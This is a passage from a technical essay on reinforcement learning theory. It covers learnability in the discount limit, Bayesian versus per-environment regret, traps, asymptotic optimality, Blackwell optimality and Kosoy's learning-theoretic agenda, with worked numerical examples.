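Since ζ(μ) does not change with γ, the right-hand side goes to zero as γ approaches one, and so does the regret in μ. At a fixed γ, the inequality may give only a weak bound. If Bayesian regret is 0.001, an environment with prior probability 0.1 has a regret of at most 0.01. For an environment with prior probability 0.0001, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because regret can never exceed 1.

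For the converse, assume that regret goes to zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches one, and choose a tolerance of 0.01. The prior probabilities add up to one, so some finite set of environments has a total probability of at least 0.995. The remaining environments add at most 0.005 to Bayesian regret, because none has a regret above 1. Each environment in the finite set has a threshold for γ above which its regret stays below 0.005. Once γ passes the largest of these thresholds, the finite set adds less than 0.005, so Bayesian regret is below 0.01. The same argument works for any other positive tolerance.

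*Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* proves this with the dominated convergence theorem, which allows exchanging a limit and an infinite sum if a fixed sequence with a finite sum bounds the terms for every γ. The prior ζ is such a sequence, since ζ(μ) · Reg(πᵧ, μ) is at most ζ(μ).

The theorem does not extend to uncountable classes, where a prior can assign probability zero to every individual environment, which makes the inequality trivial.

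### Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable class

Suppose some family πᵧ learns a countable class, and a prior gives every member of the class positive probability. By the equivalence theorem, the Bayesian regret of πᵧ goes to zero. The Bayes-optimal policy for each γ has the lowest Bayesian regret of all policies, so its Bayesian regret lies between zero and that of πᵧ and also goes to zero. By the other direction of the theorem, the Bayes-optimal policies have vanishing regret in every member. They therefore learn the class, and finding them doesn't require knowing πᵧ.

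Kosoy describes this result as a "frequentist" justification for Bayesian agents because it rests on their performance in each environment, not on their average performance. The choice of prior doesn't affect the conclusion, but it does affect how quickly regret falls. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy proves the same for any family whose prior-expected value gets arbitrarily close to the highest possible as γ approaches one, so exact optimality isn't necessary. According to *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, posterior sampling comes close enough and runs in polynomial time when there are no traps.

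The result also implies that a class is not learnable if, for even one prior on the class, the lowest attainable Bayesian regret does not approach zero as γ approaches one. For the a-safe and b-safe environments that minimum is γ min(p, 1−p), so the pair is not learnable.

### Bandits and communicating environments

Any countable class of bandits with finitely many actions is learnable. The agent can learn by mostly taking the action with the best average so far and trying the others less and less often. For two levers, the bird's single trial period is enough. Pressing each lever k times adds at most k(1−γ) to the regret. If the levers' average yields differ by Δ, the probability of then choosing the wrong one is at most e^(−kΔ²). Wrong choices therefore add at most Δe^(−kΔ²) to the expected regret, which is never more than 1/√(2ek), whatever the gap. With an effective horizon of a million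 steps and k = 10,000, the total regret is below 0.015 for every pair of levers. If k grows with the horizon, but more slowly, even the worst-case regret goes to zero.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* also includes a theorem for communicating environments with finitely many states, where for any two states some policy is certain to get from the first to the second. The theorem covers environments whose states the agent cannot see, but the reasoning is simplest when it can see them and the class is finite. The agent begins with k random actions. Random actions eventually lead from any state to any other, so over a long enough trial the agent tries every action in every state many times. It can then identify the true environment with high probability and follow the optimal policy for it. The trial may leave the agent in a bad state, but recovering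 takes a number of steps that doesn't depend on γ. If k grows slowly enough as γ approaches one, the total regret goes to zero. This strategy fails for the a-safe and b-safe environments because the random trial would itself be fatal.

A further theorem shows that a countable class of environments is learnable if every finite subset of it is. The proof lists the environments and, for each n, takes a family of policies that learns the first n. At a given γ, the agent uses the policy from the nth family, where n is the largest number, up to the effective horizon, for which that family's regret is at most 1/n in each of the first n environments. This n grows without limit as γ approaches one, because each family eventually meets its own bound. Any particular environment is therefore eventually among the first n, and the regret in it is then at most 1/n, which tends to zero.

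Every subset of a learnable class is learnable, and a countable class is unlearnable only if one of its finite subsets is unlearnable. A countable class is therefore never unlearnable merely because it is infinite.

### A trap the agent can learn about safely

A class of environments may contain traps and still be learnable. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that no guarantee is possible when the same action leads to a trap in some environments but is necessary for a near-optimal value in others, and the agent cannot tell these environments apart before it acts. A safe test can let the agent distinguish them first.

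The agent in s₁ now has a third action, a test that keeps it in s₁ but yields no reward for that step. Each test indicates that either a or b is the fatal action and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The agent runs the test k times and from then on takes the action that the majority of results indicate is safe. The tests reduce normalised value by at most k(1−γ), and by Hoeffding's inequality the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−0.32k).

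At γ = 0.9999, 30 tests add at most 0.003 to the regret, and the probability that the majority result is wrong is below 0.0001. The regret is therefore at most about 0.0031 in both environments. Without the test, the lowest possible Bayesian regret under an even prior is about 0.5.

As in the lever trial, k has to grow with the horizon for regret to vanish, and logarithmic growth is enough. At an effective horizon of a million steps, 44 tests add at most 0.000044 to the regret and reduce the risk to less than one in a million.

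The agent can skip most of the tests by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. If it stops when one verdict leads the other by five, it needs about six tests on average, and its regret at γ = 0.9999 is at most about 0.0006. The Bayes-optimal policy under an even prior does at least as well.

Posterior sampling, however, never runs the test, because testing is not optimal in either environment. Its Bayesian regret under an even prior therefore stays near 0.5 at long horizons. Learnability guarantees that Bayes-optimal policies succeed, but an algorithm with good bounds for trap-free environments may still fail.

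The example also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose a hidden fault, present from the start in 10% of runs, makes every verdict wrong. Repeating the test then gives no new information. An agent with an even prior does best to trust the verdict, but it still ends up in s₂ in 10% of runs. Its Bayesian regret stays near 0.1 however long the horizon is, so this class is not learnable.

### Kosoy's case for guarantees in each environment

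Kosoy set out her research programme in 2018 and revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that could be used to prove that a particular AI design is aligned under stated assumptions. She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments. That class is not learnable, because it includes pairs such as the a-safe and b-safe environments. AIXI achieves the highest possible average value under its prior, but this does not guarantee that its regret vanishes across the class.

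Kosoy asks for more than high average performance, partly because she considers a fact learned when the agent's behaviour is optimal given that fact. An agent has therefore learned which environment it is in when its regret there goes to zero. A theory of such guarantees would show what an agent can learn and how much data it needs, including whether an AI system could learn human values in a practical amount of time.

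Kosoy also argues that we observe only one universe, and that a good average over many possible universes does not explain why an agent would do well in ours. Finally, she points out that humans evolved gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some guarantee that extends well beyond the conditions that shaped them.

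The evolutionary argument is the weakest of these, because natural selection might have given humans a prior that suits this universe. For a countable learnable class, the equivalence theorem also removes most of the disagreement, since average regret vanishes exactly when regret vanishes in each environment. The choice of criterion matters when the class contains traps that no policy can reliably avoid. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* refers to a debate about the 2018 agenda, over whether to define intelligence by diminishing regret or by Bayes-optimality. Kosoy acknowledges there that traps cause problems for the regret criterion, while Bayes-optimality remains well defined.

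Kosoy acknowledges another difficulty with the argument about our single universe. A guarantee for every member of a class covers our universe only if our universe belongs to the class, and a realistic agent cannot hold a complete model of a world more complex than itself.

An example adapted from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how badly a policy that learns a class can do outside it. An agent gets a reward of 1 for action a and 0 for action b, whatever it observes. The class contains only bandits, in which each observation, a 0 or a 1, depends only on the latest action. The agent takes b as long as its observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and takes a forever once this pattern breaks. In any bandit the pattern soon breaks, and the agent loses fewer than three rewards on average, so the policy learns the class. In an environment that produces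 the pattern forever, the agent always takes b and has a regret of 1.

### How slow learning can be

Learnability only requires regret to approach zero as the discount factor approaches one, and this may happen extremely slowly even without traps. Kosoy's example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is a password-guessing game. The agent enters n binary digits into a terminal, one per step. If they match the password, it reaches a state where it earns 1 per step for as long as it chooses to stay. If they don't, it returns to the start. It earns nothing in any other state.

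An agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other in fewer than 2n steps, so the game is communicating. The class of all 2ⁿ passwords is learnable, because the agent can try them one by one. A wrong guess rules out only one password, so if all are equally likely, the search takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average, at n steps each. At long horizons, the regret is roughly this search time divided by the effective horizon.

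| Password length | Average search time in steps | Effective horizon for a regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 20 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 40 | 22 trillion | 2,200 trillion |

Kosoy uses the password game to rule out a natural kind of regret bound. These bounds measure how much the agent has to learn by the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. They limit total regret to a power of this length times a power of the diameter and a power of the horizon, with the horizon's exponent below one. In the game, the program length and the diameter grow only in proportion to n. Over 2ⁿ steps, the agent can try at most 1/n of the passwords, so it loses almost all of the available reward. For large n, such a bound would allow it to lose only a tiny fraction.

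The expectation comes from bandits, where Russo and Van Roy's regret bound grows with the square root of the prior's entropy. A random password of 20 binary digits has an entropy of only about 13.9 nats. But the bound also depends on the information ratio, which is very large when nearly every guess fails and reveals almost nothing. Posterior sampling bounds that depend on the number of states don't conflict with the example either, because the game has 2ⁿ states.

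Suppose the class contains passwords of every length. Any finite subset consists of finite communicating environments, so the whole class is learnable. However long the horizon, though, some passwords are too long to find in time, so worst-case regret stays close to 1. Bayesian regret does vanish, but how fast depends on the prior. If length n has probability 1/(n(n+1)) and all passwords of a given length are equally likely, the lowest attainable Bayesian regret is still about 0.06 at an effective horizon of a million steps. It falls below 0.01 only at horizons of more than 10³⁰ steps.

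### Checking whether a class is learnable

Kosoy has claimed that even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard. A prior is learnable here if some family of policies has vanishing Bayesian regret under it. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give polynomial-time algorithms for many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Kosoy gave no proof, and none seems to have been published.

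A short argument supports her for finite classes. It uses satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "x is true or y is false", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them.

Each clause defines an environment, in which the agent sets the variables to true or false in a fixed order. As soon as a choice satisfies the clause, the agent moves to a state with reward 1 forever. If it sets every variable without satisfying the clause, it moves to a state with reward 0 forever. The agent doesn't know which clause applies, and until one of these moves occurs, it observes the same things in every environment.

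If some assignment satisfies every clause, an agent that follows it reaches the good state in every environment. The delay is at most the number of variables, so regret vanishes as γ approaches one and the class is learnable. If no assignment satisfies every clause, every assignment is fatal in at least one environment. With m clauses, even a randomized policy fails in some environment with probability at least 1/m. Its regret there cannot vanish, so the class is not learnable.

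A fast test for learnability would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. The environments in this argument have no randomness and only two more states than there are variables, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining the environments. Some sufficient conditions for learnability are much easier to check. For example, we can tell whether a finite environment with known transition probabilities and visible states is communicating by checking whether a chain of possible transitions leads from every state to every other.

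## Why the discount limit differs from learning over time

Learnability, the discount-limit standard, allows a separate policy for each discount factor and counts value from the first step. Asymptotic optimality, which Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), instead requires a single agent with a fixed discount factor to eventually act as well as possible from the situation it has reached. An agent can meet either standard without meeting the other.

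### Counting value from the present

Write h for the history so far and V(π, μ | h) for the normalised value that π collects from the present step onwards. Best(μ | h) is the highest such value that any policy can still attain. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every environment μ in the class,

Best(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0

as the history grows, where π itself has chosen the actions in h. Both terms start from the same history, so a past mistake lowers the benchmark along with the agent's own value.

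In the trap pair from the first section, suppose an agent takes a on its first step and b on its second. Whichever action is fatal, the agent is in s₂ after at most two steps. Its regret is γ² in the a-safe environment and γ in the b-safe one, so at γ = 0.9999 it loses almost all the achievable value in both. But from the third step on, every policy earns zero, so the difference above is also zero and the agent is asymptotically optimal in both environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) remark in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent in a trap is finally acting optimally.

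| | Discount limit | Asymptotic optimality |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | γ approaches one | Time passes, γ stays fixed |
| Value counts from | The first step | The present step |
| Benchmark | Best policy from the start | Best policy from the present history |
| Agent that destroys itself at once | Regret near 1 | Optimal |

The standards also measure different stretches of reward. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) gives the example of a reward sequence of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. Its long-run average is one half, and the normalised value from the first step approaches one half as γ approaches one. With γ fixed, the normalised value from the current step keeps swinging between nearly 1 and nearly 0, because the runs become much longer than the effective horizon.

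Since the history is random, there are several versions of asymptotic optimality. The strong version requires the difference to go to zero with probability one. Optimality in mean requires only that the expected difference go to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes if they become ever less likely. The weak version requires the average difference over all past steps to go to zero with probability one. No deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every computable environment, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a randomised policy that is, if its effective horizon stays bounded.

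### Learning in the discount limit only

An agent can also pass the first standard and fail the second even when there are no traps. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other either gives 0 forever or gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the case where it gives 0 forever, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, ….

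This class is learnable. The agent can test the uncertain action once, at a step that increases more slowly than the horizon, and keep taking it if it gives a good reward. As the horizon grows, the test eventually comes late enough for any particular i, and the reward lost by waiting becomes negligible. By the theorem in the previous section, the Bayes-optimal policies have vanishing regret in every member of the class.

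At any fixed γ, though, the Bayes-optimal agent gives up testing if the action keeps failing. After a failed test at step m, the probability that the action will ever pay is q = 1/(m+3). Another test is worth at most

(1−q) · γ/2 + q,

whereas never testing again is worth 1/2. The test is the worse choice once m + 3 exceeds the effective horizon plus one. For γ = 0.9 and a failure at step 100, a further test is worth at most about 0.455. If the action starts to pay after the last test, the agent earns 1/2 forever while 1 is available.

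Laurent Orseau proved a general version of this result, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reproduces. In the class of all computable environments, no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect" because the agent eventually judges its current strategy good enough and further exploration not worthwhile.

### Posterior sampling keeps exploring

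Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment. Their version draws a new environment once per effective horizon, and the theorem requires no assumption about traps.

The true environment μ never loses all its posterior probability, so the agent keeps drawing it and trying its optimal policy. Meanwhile the agent's predictions about its own future observations become accurate. Suppose another environment ρ also keeps a substantial probability. The agent then has a substantial chance of following either optimal policy, π_μ or π_ρ, so μ and ρ must make almost the same predictions under both. If the values in the two environments differ by at most δ under each policy, then from the present history

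Best(μ) ≤ V(π_μ, ρ) + δ ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) + δ ≤ V(π_ρ, μ) + 2δ.

The middle step holds because π_ρ is optimal for ρ. An agent that draws ρ by mistake therefore loses at most 2δ, and δ shrinks as the predictions improve.

None of this depends on how the agent reached its present history. With an even prior over the trap pair, posterior sampling enters s₂ with probability one half, and the theorem holds whether or not it does. For this reason, Leike and his co-authors advise taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt."

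### Recoverability

To get from asymptotic optimality to low regret, they add a condition on the environment. Let one agent act optimally for t steps and another follow any other policy, however bad, and let both act optimally afterwards. The environment is recoverable if the largest possible gap between their expected remaining values,

|E[Best(μ | h), optimal start] − E[Best(μ | h), other start]|,

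goes to zero as t grows.

Undiscounted regret is the total reward an agent loses over the first T steps compared with the best policy for those steps. This regret provably grows more slowly than T if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment is recoverable, the discount weights stay positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

The theorem needs recoverability because regret compares the agent with one that acted well from the start. Asymptotic optimality only brings the agent close to the best value available from its current position. Recoverability makes that value close to the best value available to an agent that has always acted optimally. Recoverability fails in the a-safe environment because the best remaining value is 1 for an agent that has always acted optimally and 0 for one that has taken action b, no matter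 how late they are compared.

With a fixed γ, the condition also excludes environments in which every mistake can be repaired. At γ = 0.99, the earlier mistake that loses 50 steps of reward lowers the remaining value by 0.395, and the bad agent can always make it just before the comparison. The gap never shrinks, because the agent looks no further ahead at step one million than at step one. To satisfy the condition, the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery as time passes. Bandits still satisfy it, since past lever presses don't affect future rewards.

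A discount with a growing horizon removes the difficulty. If the weight of step t is e^(−√t)/√t, the effective horizon grows roughly like √t. The same 50-step mistake then lowers the remaining value by about 0.22 at step 10,000, by 0.025 at step one million and by 0.0025 at step 100 million.

Low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality in mean, even in a bandit. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and an agent presses the worse lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses a total reward of only 20 in the first million steps. But at each of those steps its value is at least 1−γ below the best available, and for a fixed γ this gap doesn't shrink over time.

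### Trying everything

Asymptotic optimality can require an agent to destroy itself. Suppose action a gives a reward of 0.9 per step, while b leads either to reward 0 forever or to reward 1 forever. The agent assigns the good outcome a probability of 0.01, but b is actually fatal. Like the safe action C earlier, taking a gives the agent no information about b, so posterior sampling has a 1% chance of choosing b at each draw. After 500 draws, the probability that the agent has destroyed itself is above 0.99.

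The Bayes-optimal agent never takes b, because b has an expected value of about 0.01 and a has 0.9. The agent's Bayesian regret is only about 0.001. But it isn't asymptotically optimal in this class, because if b were the good action, the agent would earn 0.9 forever when it could earn 1. In his thesis, Leike credits Toby Ord with the general formulation: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

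Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about agents that are strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Their No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, any event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability one either happen or become inaccessible.

An event stays accessible if a situation that a program can recognise recurs infinitely often and some computable policy, started in that situation, would cause the event within a fixed number of steps with probability above a fixed ε. If the agent tried this policy only n times, its experience would be the same in a second computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the policy has had n + 1 trials, and then gives reward 1 forever. In that second environment, the agent would repeatedly pass up a value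 of 1, which contradicts strong optimality. So the agent must try the policy infinitely often, and each separate trial has a chance above ε of causing the event. If ε is 0.001, the probability that 10,000 trials pass without the event is below 0.00005.

For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion covers situations that make up a fraction of all steps that doesn't shrink to zero. Cohen and colleagues count posterior sampling among these agents, although the 2016 paper proves only that it is optimal in mean and leaves open whether it is weakly optimal. The distinction doesn't matter in the example with actions a and b, because the constant 1% chance is enough.

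Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach its destruction, and how alarming the theorem is depends partly on this definition. They argue that a capable agent in the real world could lose this ability only by losing many others, but the definition would also fit an agent that had moved somewhere safe. The theorem also sets no deadline, so an agent might space its trials so widely that destruction comes very late. The assumption about the class of environments matters more. An agent that gives no probability to last-minute rewards of this kind can stop exploring, but it then has no guarantee in environments that contain them.

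### A policy for each discount factor

The discount limit avoids rewarding an agent for its own destruction, but it gives no guarantee about a single agent that runs indefinitely. At γ = 0.9999, the steps after the first 100,000 carry less than 0.005% of the weight, so regret can be small even if the agent does badly in them. A later section covers the implications for late destruction. Taking the limit of the policies doesn't solve the problem because, as Hutter points out, the limit policy can perform very poorly.

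In a variant of one of his examples, an agent earns nothing while it waits, and if it acts at step k, it earns 1 − 1/k at every later step. Waiting one more step is worthwhile as long as k² is less than the effective horizon, so the optimal agent acts at about step 10 for γ = 0.99 and step 100 for γ = 0.9999. Each of these policies has zero regret at its own discount factor, but in the limit as γ approaches 1, the agent waits forever and earns nothing.

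Raising the discount factor γ as the agent ages doesn't help in general, because the agent may later abandon its earlier plans. If its effective horizon always exceeds the square of its age, the agent in this example postpones acting at every step.

Hutter instead recommends weights that shrink more slowly than geometric ones, such as 1/(k(k+1)) for step k. Half the weight remaining at step k then lies within the next k steps, so the horizon grows with the agent's age. Because the weights are fixed from the start, the optimal plan stays the same over time. In the waiting example, however, the agent acts at step 2 or 3 and gets only 1/2 or 2/3 per step. The horizon also grows too fast for the 2016 theorem on sublinear regret to apply.

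### Blackwell optimality

With a fixed γ, it can be optimal to give up reward in the distant future even when the agent knows the environment completely. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps and 0 forever after, while another gives 0.5 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the first action has a normalized discounted value of 1 − γ¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for the second. The optimal policy therefore chooses the first action and has zero discounted regret, but after the first 100 steps its undiscounted loss relative to the second action grows by 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.9999, the first action has a value of only about 0.01, so the optimal policy chooses the second.

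A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and one. Here the threshold is about 0.993, and taking 0.5 forever is Blackwell-optimal. According to *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy, which also attains the highest long-run average reward. The proof needs to consider only finitely many policies. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The policy for the last segment is Blackwell-optimal. The waiting example has no such policy because its rewards depend on the step number, which a finite set of states cannot record.

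Blackwell optimality thus rules out policies that look good only because the horizon is short. It is also stricter than vanishing normalised regret. An agent that wastes its first 1,000 steps and then acts perfectly may have normalised regret that goes to zero, but it is not Blackwell-optimal if the waste reduced its reward.

Finding a high enough γ is harder. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes an agent that can stay and collect a small reward ε or walk n steps to a much larger reward, here set to 1. Staying is optimal as long as ε > γⁿ. With ε = 0.01, γ must exceed about 0.9954 for a walk of 1,000 steps to be optimal, and about 0.99995 for one of 100,000. If the walks can be arbitrarily long, no single γ below one is high enough for all of them.

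Blackwell optimality also presupposes a known environment. Each environment in the trap pair has a Blackwell-optimal policy, but no policy is Blackwell-optimal in both.

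## How averaging over a prior hides fatal environments

An agent can have Bayesian regret close to zero and still be certain to destroy itself in some environments. A fatal environment may have too little prior weight to affect the average much, or the set of fatal environments may change as the discount factor rises. The true environment may also have prior probability zero, or lie outside the class over which the prior is defined.

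### A small weight

Regret never exceeds 1, so an environment with prior probability 0.001 adds at most 0.001 to Bayesian regret, even if the agent destroys itself there on the first step. An agent with regret 1 in that environment and 0 in all others has the same Bayesian regret as an agent with regret 0.001 in every environment.

The average can even favour a policy that can destroy the agent. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 1 at every step, except in one environment with a prior weight of 0.001, where it destroys the agent at once. A safe action gives 0.99 everywhere and no information about which environment is the true one. Always taking the risky action gives a regret of 0.99 in the fatal environment and 0 in the others, so the Bayesian regret is 0.00099. Always taking the safe action gives a regret of 0 in the fatal environment and 0.01 in the others, so the Bayesian regret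 is 0.00999, about ten times as high. The risky policy is Bayes-optimal whenever the fatal environment's weight is below 0.01, as it is here.

These figures are the same at every γ. The lowest Bayesian regret any policy can reach is 0.00099, so a designer who insists that it go to zero would notice the problem, but one who accepts any value below 0.01 would not.

*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* uses Markov's inequality to describe what a low average guarantees. Environments whose regret is at least M times the Bayesian regret have a total prior weight of at most 1/M. If Bayesian regret is 0.001, environments with a regret of 0.5 or more have a total prior weight of at most 0.002. The inequality does not show which environments these are, and they can change with the discount factor.

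### Warnings that come too late

Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to destruction. At step k, a reliable warning shows which door is fatal. The agent earns nothing while it waits. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, the prior contains two equally likely environments, one for each choice of fatal door, which together have weight 2⁻ᵏ.

Consider an agent that waits at most m steps for the warning and then guesses. Waiting costs it at most m(1−γ) in normalised value. With probability 2⁻ᵐ, no warning comes in that time, and half of all guesses are fatal. Therefore

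BR ≤ m(1−γ) + 2⁻ᵐ/2.

At γ = 0.99999 and m = 20, this bound is about 0.0002, nearly all of it from waiting. Yet in every environment with k above 20, the agent dies half the time. If m grows like the logarithm of the effective horizon, both terms go to zero, as in these examples:

| Discount factor | Longest wait (m) | Bound on Bayesian regret | Total weight of environments with a later warning |
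|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7 | 0.074 | 0.0078 |
| 0.9999 | 14 | 0.0014 | 0.00006 |
| 0.999999 | 20 | 0.00002 | 0.000001 |

Each environment becomes safe once m reaches that environment's k, so this family of policies learns the class. But at every γ the agent still dies half the time in infinitely many environments, and worst-case regret never falls below one half. An actual agent has one discount factor, so a proof that regret vanishes in every environment as γ approaches one does not show that the agent's γ is high enough for the environment it faces.

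The Bayes-optimal agent is safer under this prior. However long it has waited, the warning has an even chance of coming at the next step, so for any γ above 2/3 the agent always waits for it instead of guessing. This result depends on how quickly the weights fall. If the total weight for each k is instead 1/(k(k+1)), then after m steps without a warning, the chance that it comes at the next step is only 1/(m+2), and waiting stops being worthwhile after about one effective horizon. At γ = 0.99999, the Bayes-optimal agent guesses after about 100,000 steps. Its Bayesian regret is only about 0.0001, but it dies half the time in every environment where the warning would have come later.

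### Environments with probability zero

In an uncountable class, Bayesian regret can vanish while regret in some environments does not. Suppose each environment is defined by an infinite string of bits and shows the agent one bit per step. The prior is uniform, as if fair coin tosses produced the string. In every environment, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step and a fatal action ends all reward. The agent takes the safe action for n steps. If all n bits were 0, it then takes the fatal action. Otherwise it keeps taking the safe action forever.

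A fraction 2⁻ⁿ of strings begin with n zeros, so Bayesian regret is at most 2⁻ⁿ. In the all-zero environment, the agent always destroys itself after n zeros, so its regret is γⁿ. With n = 13 and γ = 0.9999, Bayesian regret is about 0.0001 and regret in the all-zero environment is 0.999. With n = 19 and γ = 0.999999, they are about 0.000002 and 0.99998. If n grows without limit but much more slowly than the effective horizon, Bayesian regret goes to zero while regret in the all-zero environment approaches 1.

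Such a policy can fail in every environment. Suppose the fatal pattern changes as γ rises, running through both patterns of length 1, then all four of length 2, all eight of length 3 and so on. Every string begins with exactly one pattern of each length, so in every environment the agent destroys itself at discount factors arbitrarily close to one. At any given γ, though, only the strings that begin with the current pattern are fatal, and their total weight still goes to zero as γ approaches one. Bayesian regret therefore converges to zero even though regret does not converge to zero in any individual environment.

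A corollary of the 2013 theorem on posterior sampling has the same limitation. Osband and colleagues show that total regret divided by T^α goes to zero in probability for any α above one half. The total prior weight of environments where this ratio exceeds any fixed positive level therefore goes to zero, but different environments may exceed it at different values of T. Their guarantee applies to a particular environment only if the prior gives it positive probability.

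An agent can have a Bayesian regret of exactly zero and still be destroyed in some environment. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 per step for every string except the all-zero one, where it destroys the agent, and another gives 0.5 per step for every string. The Bayes-optimal agent takes the first action immediately, because the all-zero string has probability zero. It would do the same after seeing a million zeros, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. A designer could give the all-zero string a positive probability, but at most countably many strings can have one.

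An average over an uncountable class can still be informative if regret is similar throughout the class. In an example from *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, the expected reward depends on how well the agent's action lines up with an unknown direction, and all directions are equally likely. By symmetry, posterior sampling has the same regret for each direction, so its Bayesian regret equals its worst-case regret. With the fatal patterns above, by contrast, two strings that differ in one early bit can have regrets of 0 and almost 1.

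### A true environment outside the prior

The previous section on learnability described a policy that learns every bandit but fails when its observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. That mistake lost the agent one reward per step, but a mistake of this kind can also be fatal. Suppose that in every environment of a class, the observations are independent tosses of a coin with some fixed bias, and one action ends all reward. The agent takes this action only if its first 20 observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Whatever the bias, this happens with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million. In an environment where the observations follow this pattern forever, the agent is certain to take the fatal action.

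Raising γ doesn't help here. Replacing the average with a maximum doesn't help either, because worst-case regret over the class is also below one in a million. The average and the maximum both cover only the environments in the class.

Learning a larger class of environments can rule out a particular failure. The class of communicating environments with finitely many hidden states includes one that alternates forever, so a policy that learns this class has to do well there. But the class leaves out an environment that shows a 1 exactly at the square-free steps, those whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, such as 4 or 9. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that a policy can learn the larger class and still fail whenever it sees this pattern. The pattern looks extremely unlikely under every hypothesis in the class, yet it follows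 a simple rule that a real environment might also follow.

The post itself calls the example contrived, and a Bayes-optimal agent avoids such a flaw under certain conditions. Suppose the agent knows that its actions don't affect its observations, and at least one hypothesis with positive weight gives every finite sequence a positive probability. Then it never takes an action if another would give more reward whatever the observation, because switching to the better action would raise its expected value.

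This protection disappears if the agent thinks its actions might affect what it observes. In another example from the post, the observations spell out a promise in Morse code that a long run of good observations will follow if, until a certain step, the agent keeps taking an action that lowers its reward. The promise is false, and the observations then spell out an apology and another promise. Under a prior in which true promises are the only likely source of such messages, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps complying for a substantial fraction of its effective horizon. The agent's hypotheses contain no traps and form a learnable class, but that class does not include the environment with the false promises.

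A less contrived prior may prevent this. The Solomonoff prior gives more weight to sequences that short programs can generate. The post cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who proved that a predictor with this prior learns a simple rule about every second bit even if the remaining bits follow no computable rule. That result concerns only prediction, and the post leaves open whether an agent that also plans for future reward would learn to ignore the messages.

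Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism addresses the problem by replacing complete environments with laws. A law fixes some regularities and leaves everything else open, and the theory evaluates a policy by its performance in the worst environment the law permits. One such law requires only that the observation be 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9. Suppose each observed 1 reduces the agent's reward. The law permits a 1 on two thirds of all steps, while the square-free pattern has a 1 on about 61% of them. If a policy responds to that pattern with a serious mistake at every step, it loses more reward from the mistakes than it saves by observing slightly fewer 1s, so it has high regret under the law. Any policy that learns a class containing this law must therefore avoid the mistake.

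The class must still contain a law close enough to the true environment, and a contrived prior can still make an infra-Bayesian agent believe the messages. According to the post, the general guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak", and neither the classical theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of how an agent should handle traps.

### Should improbable dangers count for little?

A Bayesian can defend the risky policy in the first example. If the fatal environment really has a probability of 0.001 and the rewards express everything that matters, the extra 0.01 of reward in the other environments outweighs the danger. A policy that minimises worst-case regret takes the risky action with a probability of only 0.01. That figure would be the same if the fatal environment had a probability of one in a trillion, because the calculation doesn't use the prior. But almost any action is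 fatal in some imaginable environment, so an agent that had to be safe in all of them could not act at all.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents the average and the worst case as alternative viewpoints. The average assumes a known prior. Osband and colleagues call the average a "natural measure of performance" but add that worst-case bounds are more common in the literature.

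Kosoy answers in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that we observe only one universe. This is a weak argument against maximising expected value. People make many decisions only once, such as whether to have a dangerous operation, and they can still reasonably weigh the outcomes by their probabilities.

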